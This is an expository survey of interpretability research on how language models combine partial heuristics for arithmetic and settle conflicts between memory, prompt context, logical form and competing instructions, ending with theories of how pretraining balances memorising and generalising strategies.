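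Neither the estimate nor the last digit is enough alone, but together they give the exact sum whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from it, because only one number that close to the estimate has the right last digit. If the estimate were 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is 10 less than the true sum. Heuristics can therefore combine into an algorithm that works across a whole domain if each one's errors stay within limits that the others can correct.

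### Whether the accounts conflict

The helix and the bag of heuristics largely describe the same circuits at different levels. A neuron that takes input from the circle of ten responds to results with a particular last digit, and one that takes input from the circle of five responds to results with a particular remainder when divided by five. Nikankin and colleagues would classify both as heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the most important neurons in GPT-J respond to the inputs or their sum in repeating patterns, most often with the same four periods as the helix. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also resemble a range rule and a last-digit rule.

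The accounts differ on how unified the computation is. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the network first constructs the sum and that later neurons read it. Nikankin and colleagues argue that many independent rules produce the answer and that the periodic features are only part of the mechanism. Both could be partly right, especially for Llama, which Kantamneni and Tegmark think likely uses modified algorithms.

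Whichever description is better, GPT-J does not have an algorithm for addition in the strict sense. It got 80.5% of sums right with numbers up to 99, but only 23% in Nikankin and colleagues' test with numbers up to 300. The prompts differed, so larger numbers may not explain the whole drop. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones. Llama's accuracy was about the same in both tests, at 98% and 97%.

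### What a sum of partial rules predicts

If answers come from a sum of partial rules, a model's reliability in a domain should depend on how often those rules single out the right answer there. Suppose a model is always right when it compares very different quantities and right 77% of the time when the quantities are close. Using the same rules in both domains, it will score about 98% where one comparison in ten is close and 86% where six in ten are.

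The same rules may also have a weaker effect on the answer in one setting than in another. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. Llama 3 8B got 96.9% of multiplications right in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in words. A core set of neurons mattered in all three formats, so the model was not using entirely separate circuits.

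Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model had solved in code or words but not in symbols, and copied these shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the multiplications. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. The failures evidently involved how strongly the shared neurons responded. But these neurons help produce the answer, so copying their activations from a successful run might supply the right answer whatever had gone wrong earlier. The experiment doesn't explain why they responded differently.

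A partial rule can also work far from where researchers first find it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature that adds a final 6 to a final 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, where the model can work out a year from a journal's volume number. When Anthropic's researchers replaced it with a feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model must still recognise that a citation calls for addition, and it could fail to do so even if it adds perfectly.

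There is much less evidence about frontier models. Most of these experiments used open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and had them answer immediately. Within that range, size alone doesn't seem to remove the heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues found a clearer bag of heuristics in Llama 3 70B than in the older GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, even though the Llama model was much more accurate.

The models in the arithmetic studies treat a number such as 226 as a single token, while the schoolbook method needs separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model that processes numbers one digit at a time might work differently. Written reasoning may also change the method. Sasaki and colleagues found that a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B often converted both quantities to the same unit before comparing them.

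Outside researchers cannot run these experiments on a model whose weights are private, and Anthropic says its own method reveals only part of what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Experiments on small models show that a network can be highly accurate by adding up partial rules, and that its errors then follow recognisable patterns. Answers that are off by exactly 10, or a drop in accuracy on close comparisons, would be a reason to suspect that a frontier model uses the same mechanism, but would not prove it.

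## How a network settles a conflict between memory, context and logical form

Researchers can create a clear conflict inside a model by giving it a false statement about something it has learned. The model then has two candidate answers, one from the prompt and one from its parametric knowledge, the knowledge stored in its weights during training.

### A stored fact against a statement in the prompt

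Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, told models that the capital of Poland is London and then asked them for the capital of Poland. They made 62,992 such prompts by pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals, and tested two families of small open models, Pythia and GPT-2. The models were more likely to give the memorised capital when the country was common in the training text, and larger models gave it more often than smaller ones.

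Yu and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how much each attention head's output raised Warsaw's score relative to London's. In Pythia-1.4B, one of the 384 heads strongly favoured the memorised capital. When they multiplied its output by −0.7, the share of answers that used the prompt's capital rose from 26% to 86% (the paper's abstract gives 88%), and the share of memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%.

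This was an early demonstration that a tiny change inside a network can reverse the outcome of a conflict. It is weaker evidence of how the model normally settles one, because a negative multiplier makes the head push against the answer it used to support instead of just switching it off. Strengthening the head raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. The head mostly promoted geographical words, and the same adjustment failed on CounterFact, a dataset that covers many other subjects. The head was therefore probably part of how this model recalls capitals rather than a general switch between memory and context.

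In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) described the conflict as a competition between a mechanism that recalls facts and one that copies from the prompt. They tested a wider range of facts with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The smallest GPT-2 model favoured the false answer in 96% of cases. The two answers' scores diverged after the fifth of the model's 12 layers, and attention heads contributed more to the gap than neurons did.

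The most important heads favouring the true answer responded to the false word and lowered its score, rather than raising the true answer's score. Two heads accounted for almost 70% of the total push against the false answer, and switching both off cut the share of true answers from 4.1% to 0.65%.

This is additive weighting in which some heads subtract from the total. Suppose copying favours Google over Apple by 5 units of log-odds and the two heads subtract 1.5, leaving +3.5, which gives Google a probability of 97%. If the heads subtracted five times as much, the total would be −2.5 and Google's probability would be 8%. Ortu and colleagues did something similar when they multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by five. True answers rose from 4% to 50% in GPT-2, and changing three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised them from 30% to 50%.

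### Heads that oppose copying in general

Heads that lower the score of a false word may do so because the word is false, or because they suppress copying of anything in the prompt. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reproduced most of the 2024 results, then separated these explanations by using a true statement, so that the prompt named the correct developer of the iPhone before the model had to supply it. If the heads respond to falsehood, strengthening them should not lower the score of the correct answer.

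When Campregher and colleagues strengthened the heads tenfold, both models gave the true answer less than 70% of the time, even though it was in the prompt. Pythia-6.9B often wrote "the" or "also" instead. The heads apparently suppress copying in general, which helps when the prompt's statement is false but makes the model less accurate when it is true.

The replication also found a flaw in the test. In 62% of GPT-2's examples, the subject contained the right answer, as in a question about who developed the "Apple A5" chip. With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these cases but in only 23% of the others. Much of the apparent factual recall may have been copying from a different part of the prompt.

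Grammar also affected GPT-2's answers. It gave the true answer 4% of the time when the false statement had the same structure as the sentence to complete, and 22% of the time when the structure was different (roughly, "Consider the iPhone. It was developed by Google."). Both versions made the same false claim, but the matching structure was an easier pattern to continue.

Changing randomly chosen heads by moderate amounts had little effect, so the heads that Ortu and colleagues identified have a special role. But that role varies with the subject matter. One head in Pythia-6.9B supported the false answer when the answer was a location and the true answer when it was a language. Its average effect was close to zero, so it would seem unimportant in an analysis based only on averages.

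*Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) examined conflicts within memory, where a model has learned inconsistent things about the same subject. In four models, the final layers settled these conflicts, but Pham and colleagues found no evidence of universal heads dedicated to doing so. They suggest that separate circuits may encode the competing facts. There may be no general mechanism for settling conflicts, only many local influences whose balance varies by subject.

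### What tips the balance

It isn't obvious which answer a model should give about Poland, because the statement in the prompt might be an error, an attempt to mislead or an update. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives an example of an update from football. A model that learned that Argentina were the World Cup champions should change its answer if the prompt reports that Spain beat them in the 2026 final. The model would get this wrong if it always trusted its memory, but always trusting the prompt would make it easy to deceive.

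Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters and added five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book. Larger models again tended to rely more on memory. The effect of a country's frequency was clear in only 17 of the 31 models and absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. These models may have been trained on so much text that even rare countries are well established in memory, or the researchers' estimate of frequency may not match their training text.

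They also checked whether the models could recall the books' authors without a false statement in the prompt. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of them. When one of these models repeats the prompt's answer, there is therefore no conflict between memory and context to settle.

Wording had the largest effects. Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital on 0% of prompts with the original question format, but on 95% when the prompt instead continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A modest shift in the scores could produce this swing if it reversed a small lead on most prompts. "Of course" may also give the model some reason to change its answer by suggesting that common knowledge is about to follow.

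Other changes gave the model no such reason. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 100 words of unrelated text on plant cells between the false statement and the question. Pythia-2.8B then used the prompt's capital 93% of the time, up from 29%. When the same text came before the false statement, it did so 41% of the time. In the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral 3, inserting the text instead reduced use of the prompt's capital by 39 percentage points. When the prompt stated the false capital twice instead of once, every Pythia model used it at least 85% of the time, even though repeating a claim doesn't make it more likely to be true.

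Larger models did make better use of the word "not". Adding it to the statement that the capital is London had little effect on the smallest Pythia model but reduced London answers by 42 points in the largest. The smallest model was evidently copying the city largely regardless of the statement's meaning.

All of these tests gave the models plain text without the usual chat format, and the main tests allowed only about ten tokens for an answer. They are a poor guide to how a reasoning model would handle the same conflict if it could write a longer answer.

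### Why plausibility leaks into judgements of validity

Belief bias is also a conflict between two sources, since an argument's form may support one verdict and the believability of its conclusion another. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* looked for the cause of this bias in the models' internal states. The researchers tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on syllogisms whose conclusions were true or false in the real world. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B had the following accuracy.

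| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The content effect is the average advantage when belief points the right way:

content effect = ½ × [(100 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] = 34.8 points

A network's internal state at a given layer is a long list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged the states in which a model was about to answer "valid", did the same for "invalid", and subtracted:

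validity direction = average state before "valid" − average state before "invalid"

They calculated a plausibility direction the same way, from a separate task in which the model judged single statements true or false. Both definitions use the model's own verdicts, whether or not they were correct.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the similarity between the validity and plausibility directions was 0.48 to 0.64. The similarity was only −0.17 to 0.13 between validity and two control directions, one for whether a request is harmless and one for whether a word names a broader category than another.

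The overlap would explain how one judgement affects the other. If the similarity is 0.6, moving a state 5 units in the plausibility direction also moves it 3 units in the validity direction. If an invalid argument starts 2 units on the "invalid" side, a believable conclusion that adds 5 units of plausibility would leave it 1 unit on the "valid" side, and the model would accept it.

Steering tests this by adding a direction to the model's internal state while it works. Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction in some late layers reversed most of the model's verdicts on validity, and the validity direction had the same effect on verdicts about truth. Across models and prompts, an increase of 0.1 in the similarity between the two directions was associated with a content effect about 5.6 points larger.

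The shared direction may instead partly represent a general tendency to say yes, since "valid" and "true" both endorse something, while "harmless" and "broader category" do not. This would still produce belief bias if a believable conclusion triggered that tendency, but the bias would come from how the model forms an answer rather than from a confused concept of validity.

To reduce the bias, the researchers calculated the average difference between the model's states in the validity task and in the plausibility task, multiplied it by 1.5, and added the result to one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 34.8 to 7.2 points, while overall accuracy barely changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%. These figures imply that accuracy rose from about 64% to 79% when belief conflicted with logic, but fell from about 99% to 86% when they agreed. Steering made the model rely less on belief, but did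 not make it much better at logic.

In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 21.3 to 4.3 points. The paper also reports that accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%, but 96.7% is also the model's accuracy with chain of thought, so it may be a copying error.

Chain of thought reduced the content effect in every comparison without making the two directions less similar, so their overlap can't fully explain how biased a model's answers are. The experiment also doesn't show where the overlap comes from. The researchers conjecture that valid arguments in training text usually have true premises, which would make the two properties hard to tell apart.

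### An instruction to reason in the wrong way

A prompt can also conflict with a task by prescribing an unsuitable method. In *Compliance versus Sensibility*, Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) gave eight models problems that called for deduction (deriving what must follow from the premises), induction (inferring a rule from examples) or abduction (finding the best explanation). Each prompt specified which form to use, often the wrong one. A language model then classified the reasoning in each response. Its classifications matched human annotators' 89% of the time.

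Tan and colleagues call a response compliant if it used the form the prompt required, and sensible if it used the form that suited the task. They report the share of responses in three of the four resulting categories, and the fourth follows by subtraction.

| | Compliant | Not compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 32.2% | 43.5% |
| Not sensible | 18.6% | 5.7% |

A response can follow the instruction and also suit the task only if the instruction itself suits the task. If each of the three instructions appeared equally often, the instruction suited the task in a third of the prompts, and the models nearly always followed it. On the other two thirds, they used the form of reasoning that suited the task about 65% of the time and followed the unsuitable instruction about 28% of the time.

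Some responses only appeared to use the requested type of reasoning. When told to use abduction, Llama 3.3 70B wrote that it would look for "the most probable and simplest hypothesis". It then used deduction instead, noting that the conclusion was already one of the premises.

Whether a model should follow an instruction to use an unsuitable method depends on what the user wants. Someone who wants the correct answer is usually better off if the model ignores the instruction. On FOLIO, a set of deductive problems, Gemini 3 Flash was right 87% of the time when it ignored such an instruction and 42% when it followed one. But on the other three datasets, the two accuracies were within about 3 percentage points of each other. These comparisons may mislead, because the problems where a model obeys may differ from those where it doesn't.

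Comparing the instructions avoids this issue because every problem appeared with all three. On FOLIO, GPT-5.1 was right 77% of the time when told to use deduction and 70% to 71% when told to use something else. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 68% and 69% with all three instructions. An unsuitable instruction therefore often did little harm to accuracy, partly because the models often ignored it.

A teacher who wants a worked example of induction would count a correct answer reached by another method as a failure. Some of the instructions were also impossible to follow literally. The deduction prompt said that the model had been given a general rule, but the number-sequence problems contained only examples. The most useful response would point this out, but the four categories don't record whether a model did.

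Tan and colleagues also report that confidence drops under conflict. After each response, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability of "true". For correct answers, this averaged 0.71 when the reasoning was compliant and 0.69 when it was not. For incorrect answers, the averages were 0.57 and 0.48. However, these averages compare compliant with non-compliant responses, not prompts with and without a conflict. Nearly all the responses to suitable instructions are in the compliant group, so part of the gap may exist because those prompts were easier.

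Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from a network's internal state, identified the instructed form of reasoning almost perfectly, even when the model didn't use it. Failure to encode the instruction therefore doesn't explain why the models didn't follow it. Probes trained to predict whether a model would follow the instruction were only moderately accurate.

Steering raised compliance by up to 29% in OLMo 3 7B, the least compliant of the models, but had mixed effects on accuracy. With the abduction instruction, the model failed to put its answer in the required format when steering was stronger, and accuracy fell. Steering away from compliance consistently improved accuracy on the abduction problems and made the model more likely to answer without reasoning.

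OLMo 3 7B scored 60% on these two-option problems when it answered directly and 25% with the deduction instruction. Guessing would give 50%, so many of the failures with the instruction were probably answers that the marking program could not read. The lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning harmed the model's judgement.

In *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang and Lei (2026) calculated directions for deduction, induction and abduction in three open models by comparing successful and failed reasoning. The three directions were almost at right angles to one another, unlike those for validity and plausibility. Steering Llama 3.1 8B in the matching direction raised its score from 49% to 55% on deduction and from 32% to 39% on abduction, with a smaller gain on induction.

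If the three forms occupy separate directions, pushing the model towards one shouldn't affect the others much. But any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, and Wang and Lei used a different dataset for each form. Each direction also raised Llama's accuracy on school mathematics from 76.3% to about 78%, which suggests that each contains something useful for problem-solving in general.

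### Text against numbers

In the conflicts described so far, one side came from training or from the nature of the task. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, put both sides in the prompt. They generated artificial series of 16 risk measurements and asked seven open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, whether the next value would be high or low. A written summary in the same prompt pointed to the opposite answer. When the prompt contained only the correct source, the models were nearly always right.

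When nothing indicated which source to trust, the four Qwen3 models favoured the numbers, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B relied more on the text, and Gemma 2 9B was the most balanced. Carletti and colleagues then added cues that should settle which source to trust. When timestamps showed that one source was more recent, most models reliably followed it. They made less use of cues that one source was unreliable. These cues were either a note that the observations behind the text were incomplete or corrupted, or the removal of half the numbers.

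In the second case, the models' choice may have been reasonable. Eight remaining measurements can still show a clear trend, and a careful reader might trust them over a vague summary. The benchmark counts this choice as an error because the researchers decided in advance that the damaged source would be the wrong one to trust.

Models were generally more accurate when the correct source came last, even though the order doesn't affect the quality of the evidence. The effect was strongest when the prompt included an incorrect forecast from an outside tool. Several Qwen3 models and Gemma 2 9B had near-zero accuracy when the measurements came before the forecast, but did much better in the reverse order. A general tendency to trust forecasting tools might be reasonable, but it would not explain why the order matters.

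### Detecting a conflict and settling it on the merits

Several of these papers suggest that models register a conflict internally even when they settle it badly. But researchers can train a probe to predict at least three things: whether there is a conflict, which side will win, and which side should win. Success at predicting one is only weak evidence about the others.

There is fairly good evidence that a network's internal states carry information about whether a conflict is present. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) compared internal states on matching prompts with and without a contradiction. It scored how well the two could be separated, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For most types of conflict, the score exceeded 0.85 in the middle to late layers. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) trained probes to detect conflicts between memory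 and prompt in factual questions and in programming. The probes transferred to some extent between the two domains, most clearly in larger models, which makes it less likely that they had only learned the wording of one dataset.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examines the second kind of signal. Developers who build products on a language model give it standing instructions in a system message, which by convention take precedence over users' requests. The researchers gave eight models contradictory system and user instructions, such as to answer in a structured data format and to answer in plain prose. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message only 10% of the time, although each instruction was easy to follow alone.

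A probe nevertheless predicted whether Llama would follow the user's or the developer's instruction with 97% accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes. A classifier that used only the type of conflict, the phrasing and which party gave which instruction reached 80%, so the internal state contained additional information. But the probe read that state at the end of the prompt, just before the answer began, when the state must differ somehow depending on which instruction the model is about to follow. The probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model represents which party it ought to follow.

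Evidence of the third kind is rarer. The validity direction doesn't provide it, because the researchers defined that direction by the model's verdicts rather than the correct ones. Li and colleagues' classifier for questions like the car-wash one comes closer, because it predicted whether an unstated requirement applied, which determines the right answer. Even there, the model often had the information but answered wrongly.

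Behaviour is a more direct test of whether a model settles conflicts on the merits, since only relevant changes should alter its answer. The models often failed this test. Adding unrelated text about plant cells, repeating a sentence or changing the order could reverse the outcome. The copy-suppressing heads failed because they suppressed true statements as well as false ones, although whether a statement is true is relevant.

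Models also respond to some relevant cues. They followed timestamps, and the larger Pythia models took account of "not". Gemma 4 31B followed the developer's instruction 45 percentage points more often when it came in the system message than when both instructions came in the user's message, so the model was using the developer's authority, not just detecting it. The results fit additive weighting, in which relevant and irrelevant cues both affect the answer. They don't fit a procedure that first identifies the better-supported side and then ignores everything else.

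Probes alone can't show what causes an answer, because they may pick up information that the network never uses or that only accompanies what it does use. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found three directions that all predicted Llama's choice well but were almost unrelated to one another. Steering with the direction that best separated the outcomes raised compliance with the system message only from 13% to 16%, while steering with the average of four directions, each from a different conflict, raised it to 53%.

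Steering provides evidence about causes because researchers change the network and measure the result. It shows that adding a direction can change the answer, but the network may not normally make that change itself. Late in the network, adding a direction may do little more than raise the score of one answer, regardless of what the earlier layers computed. Strong steering can also break the model. In one of the Llama tests, compliance appeared to rise to 28%, but 98% of the responses were endless repetitions.

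Removing a component tests whether the network depends on it. When Ortu and colleagues switched off two heads in GPT-2, most of the few true answers disappeared, which showed that those heads contributed to the true answers. It did not show whether the heads would treat a true statement the same way. In a different experiment, the heads' behaviour stayed the same when the statement's truth changed.

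## How pretraining sets the weight of each strategy

A network starts with random weights, so if one model repeats a false capital from the prompt and another recalls the true one, the difference must come from training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, have the best-developed theory of how training determines how much a model relies on each strategy. They studied small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on artificial tasks, where they could write down the competing strategies exactly.

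### Two ways to guess the next ball

In the simplest task, an urn contains a fixed mix of coloured balls. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back, and the network has to predict the next colour. Before training, the researchers randomly generate a set of urns, and each training sequence comes from one of them. The number of urns in the set is called the task diversity.

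The memorizing predictor uses the mix in every training urn. It works out how likely each urn is to have produced the balls so far, then averages the mixes accordingly:

P_M(colour) = sum over training urns of P(urn | balls so far) × share of that colour in the urn

The generalizing predictor ignores the training urns and treats every possible mix as equally likely at the start. The best prediction is then to count the balls so far, adding one imaginary ball of each colour:

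P_G(colour) = (balls of that colour so far + 1) / (all balls so far + number of colours)

Suppose there are only two training urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%, with the rest blue. After a single red ball, the memorizing predictor gives red a probability of 77% and the generalizing predictor gives it 67%. The memorizing predictor is in effect a heuristic whose domain is the training urns, and it does better on them because it only has to identify the urn. If a new urn is half red and the first 20 balls are 10 red and 10 blue, the generalizing predictor gives red 50%. The memorizing predictor gives the second training urn a probability of 99.7%, so it gives red only about 20%.

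### Fit against complexity

In the theory, a trained network's output is a weighted average of the two predictions:

P = w × P_M + (1 − w) × P_G

If the memorizing predictor gives a token a probability of 0.9, the generalizing predictor gives it 0.2, and w is 0.7, the output is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The weight comes from a second formula:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

Here η is the log-odds in favour of memorizing. In the first term, which measures fit, N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training sequences. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what actually came next. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, reflects that a network learns less from each further step. γ is a scaling constant.

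The second term measures complexity:

ΔK = ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

K_M and K_G are the lengths, in bits, of the shortest programs that implement each predictor. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed each predictor's code and data with several standard methods and used the smallest result as an estimate. The memorizing predictor stores every urn, so its program grows with task diversity. The exponent β determines how heavily a predictor's complexity counts against it.

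The formula is Bayes' theorem in logarithms. Strategies with longer programs start with a lower prior probability. Training then raises or lowers each strategy's probability according to how well it predicts the data.

Suppose α is 0.5, γ × ΔL is 0.1 and ΔK is 10. After 2,500 steps, η is 0.1 × 50 − 10 = −5, and memorizing has a weight of 0.7%. After 10,000 steps, η is zero and the weight is 50%. After 22,500 steps, η is +5 and the weight is 99.3%. If a larger set of urns doubled ΔK to 20, the weight would reach 50% after 40,000 steps instead of 10,000.

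Averaging probabilities differs from adding log-odds, although the two happen to agree in the example above. The log-odds for 0.9 and 0.2 are +2.20 and −1.39, which sum to +0.81, also 69%. But if the first predictor's probability rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the average rises only to 76%, while the summed log-odds give 99.6%. A strategy can't move an average by more than its weight, however strong its cue is.

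The car-wash results look more like a sum than an average. If a model averaged a distance rule with a rule that always favours driving, its score would level off at short distances, where the distance rule is almost certain. Instead, the measured curves ran roughly parallel to the coffee curves. The theory may therefore describe how training balances two whole strategies, but not how a large model combines cues within one answer.

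The weight w also depends only on training. Each predictor uses the balls in the prompt to make its prediction, but training has already fixed how much each prediction counts.

### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested networks on inferring a linear relationship from examples and on labelling an item after seeing other labelled items. They trained networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks. Without looking inside the networks, they fitted only α, β and γ to 80% of the combinations of task diversity and training time and kept the rest for testing. They needed a new fit for each network size and task format. The formula's predictions had an average R² of 0.97 with the networks' outputs on the linear task, a rank correlation of 0.97 on the urns and an agreement of 0.92 on labelling.

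Networks trained on few tasks soon behaved like the memorizing predictor, while those trained on many stayed closer to the generalizing predictor throughout ordinary training. With an intermediate number of tasks, the networks first generalized and later switched to memorizing, a pattern known as transient generalization. The formula explains this switch. Its complexity term dominates early in training and favours the simpler general strategy, but the memorizing strategy's advantage in fit grows with training and eventually outweighs that term.

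The formula also predicts that the switch takes disproportionately longer as task diversity increases. Wurgaft and colleagues trained most of the urn networks for 100,000 steps, but they trained one with 256 urns for 2 million steps and one with 512 for 10 million. The results broadly matched the prediction, except for the last two switches they observed.

Networks with wider layers memorized more and had a smaller fitted complexity penalty. This is at least consistent with larger language models relying more on memorized capitals.

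The theory fits the results less closely than the averages suggest. The theory applies only after an initial period of training, because at first neither predictor describes the network well. In three versions of the labelling task, the researchers had to multiply the estimated size of the generalizing predictor's code by five to get a good fit. The move to memorizing also often stalled partway, although the formula predicts a complete move. Gradually reducing the size of the training updates sometimes helped.

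### A race between circuits

The two predictors might describe the network's behaviour without corresponding to separate mechanisms inside it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for the circuits behind them. Reddy is also one of Wurgaft's co-authors. The study used sequences of ten symbols in which the probability of each symbol depends on the previous symbol. Each table of these probabilities is called a chain, and the number of chains in training corresponds to the number of urns.

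In this network, at least, the best general strategy and the best memorizing strategy used different mechanisms. The general strategy used an induction head, a pair of attention layers that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages what came next. The memorizing strategy used what the researchers call a task recognition head. It averages information about all neighbouring pairs in the sequence into a summary that identifies the chain, and a later layer supplies that chain's probabilities. When the researchers replaced one chain's summary with another's, the network predicted according to the second chain.

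The network developed the induction head before memorizing if it was trained on more than about 94 chains, but with fewer it memorized without developing the head first. Near this threshold, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. Among 64 networks trained on 94 chains, some formed the head early and others had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race. Suppose the output is a mixture of two circuits, a and b:

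P = θ × P_a + (1 − θ) × P_b

Training increases θ whenever circuit a gives the correct symbol a higher probability than circuit b does. θ also scales the learning signal circuit a gets from each example, and 1 − θ scales circuit b's. When θ reaches 0.9, circuit b gets a tenth of the signal it would get alone. If θ adjusts quickly, a small early lead can leave circuit a with most of the weight, even if circuit b would have been better in the end.

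They tested this by slowing only the induction head's learning, which roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorization, by giving the network the identity of each chain, raised the threshold about tenfold. The first result is more informative because slowing the induction head changed neither the data nor what the network could represent. Each strategy's fit and complexity stayed the same, yet memorization won in cases where it would otherwise have lost. The formula could account for this only by changing its fitted constants. Calling the outcome "rational" therefore overstates the case, since the outcome also depends on which circuit forms first.

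Gibson and colleagues estimate a second threshold at around 7,000 chains, above which the network would never switch to memorizing because it couldn't store and retrieve that many. They extrapolate this from how the delay before the switch lengthens as the number of chains grows. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute an earlier claim that networks trained on enough tasks only get closer to the general strategy. In their linear task, even networks that still generalized well were drifting towards memorization. The two findings are compatible if those networks had room to store all their tasks.

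### Strategies that share parts

Competing strategies can also help each other form. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network on prompts containing two labeled handwritten characters and a third for it to label. The third was always the same kind of character as one of the first two, and each of the 12,800 kinds kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore copy the label of the matching character in the prompt, or it could use the label it had learned for that character in training and find that label in the prompt, regardless of which character it was attached to.

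Swapping the two labels puts these strategies in conflict, much like telling a language model that London is the capital of Poland. The network usually followed the prompt early in training, but later it almost always followed its memory.

The second layer worked in nearly the same way before and after the switch, picking a label from the prompt and copying it to the output, while the first layer changed its role. When the researchers randomized the labels so that only the prompt was useful, the network learned very slowly. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up relying on memory, because both strategies used that layer. The strategy that eventually replaced the temporary one had therefore helped it to form. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

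A small change to the training data also changed whether the network relied on its prompt or on what it had stored in its weights. In the original data, the matching character in the prompt was usually a different drawing of the same character. When the drawing was identical, copying from the prompt became easier, and the network kept doing it. Copying also showed no sign of fading by the end of training in a 12-layer network.

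### What training rewards and what it never tests

A strategy's fit is an average over the training data, so a domain that rarely appears there has little influence on which strategy wins. For example, the quick rule adds 38 and 56 without carrying, and the schoolbook procedure beats it only on sums that require a carry. If half the sums in training require one, the procedure's average advantage is 50 times as large as if only 1% do. With α at 0.5, the formula implies that the procedure would take 2,500 times as many steps to overtake the quick rule in the 1% case. Nobody has tested the formula on this problem, and the figure depends on α. But a network trained mostly on round prices would improve its fit only slightly by learning to carry, and it would then fail for a user whose sums require it.

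The general procedure is the more complex strategy in this example but the simpler one in the urn task. A bias towards simplicity can therefore favour an algorithm over a long list of memorized cases, or a crude heuristic over an algorithm. Longer training favours whichever strategy fits the training data best, which may be an algorithm rather than memorization if the data are varied enough. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the same trade-off could explain why some language-modelling networks learn a grammar and others a bag of heuristics, but they leave this to future work.

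A weight that suits the training data can be badly wrong just outside it. With a weight of 0.9 on memorizing, the network in the two-urn example would give red a probability of about 23% after seeing 10 red and 10 blue balls from a new urn in which half the balls are red. It cannot reduce the weight in response to an unfamiliar urn. This result is also an extrapolation, because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to sequences from training tasks. However, their networks did get worse on new tasks as they moved towards memorizing.

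Bhatia's puzzle network had the same problem with nearly finished boards, having seen almost none in training. Bhatia points out that human learners show the opposite pattern, finding such boards easiest. The distribution of a network's training data is a better guide to where its strategy will stop working than a person's sense of which problems are hard.

### Tracing reasoning back to documents

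The theory is hard to test on a large language model because researchers can't list the model's strategies, let alone estimate how complex each one is. But they can look for signs of memorizing and generalizing by examining which training documents contributed to an answer.

Retraining the model without each document would be far too expensive, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions:

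influence = (gradient of the answer's loss)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the document's loss)

A gradient lists how the loss would change if each weight in the network changed slightly. H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights, and its inverse corrects for some weights moving more easily than others. The superscript T makes the result a single number, which is positive if learning from the document made the answer more likely.

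In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered simple arithmetic, the slope of a line and linear equations.

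If a model answers by retrieval, the most influential documents should contain the answer. Ruis and colleagues found the answer in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For reasoning questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, even though answers to many of the individual steps appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

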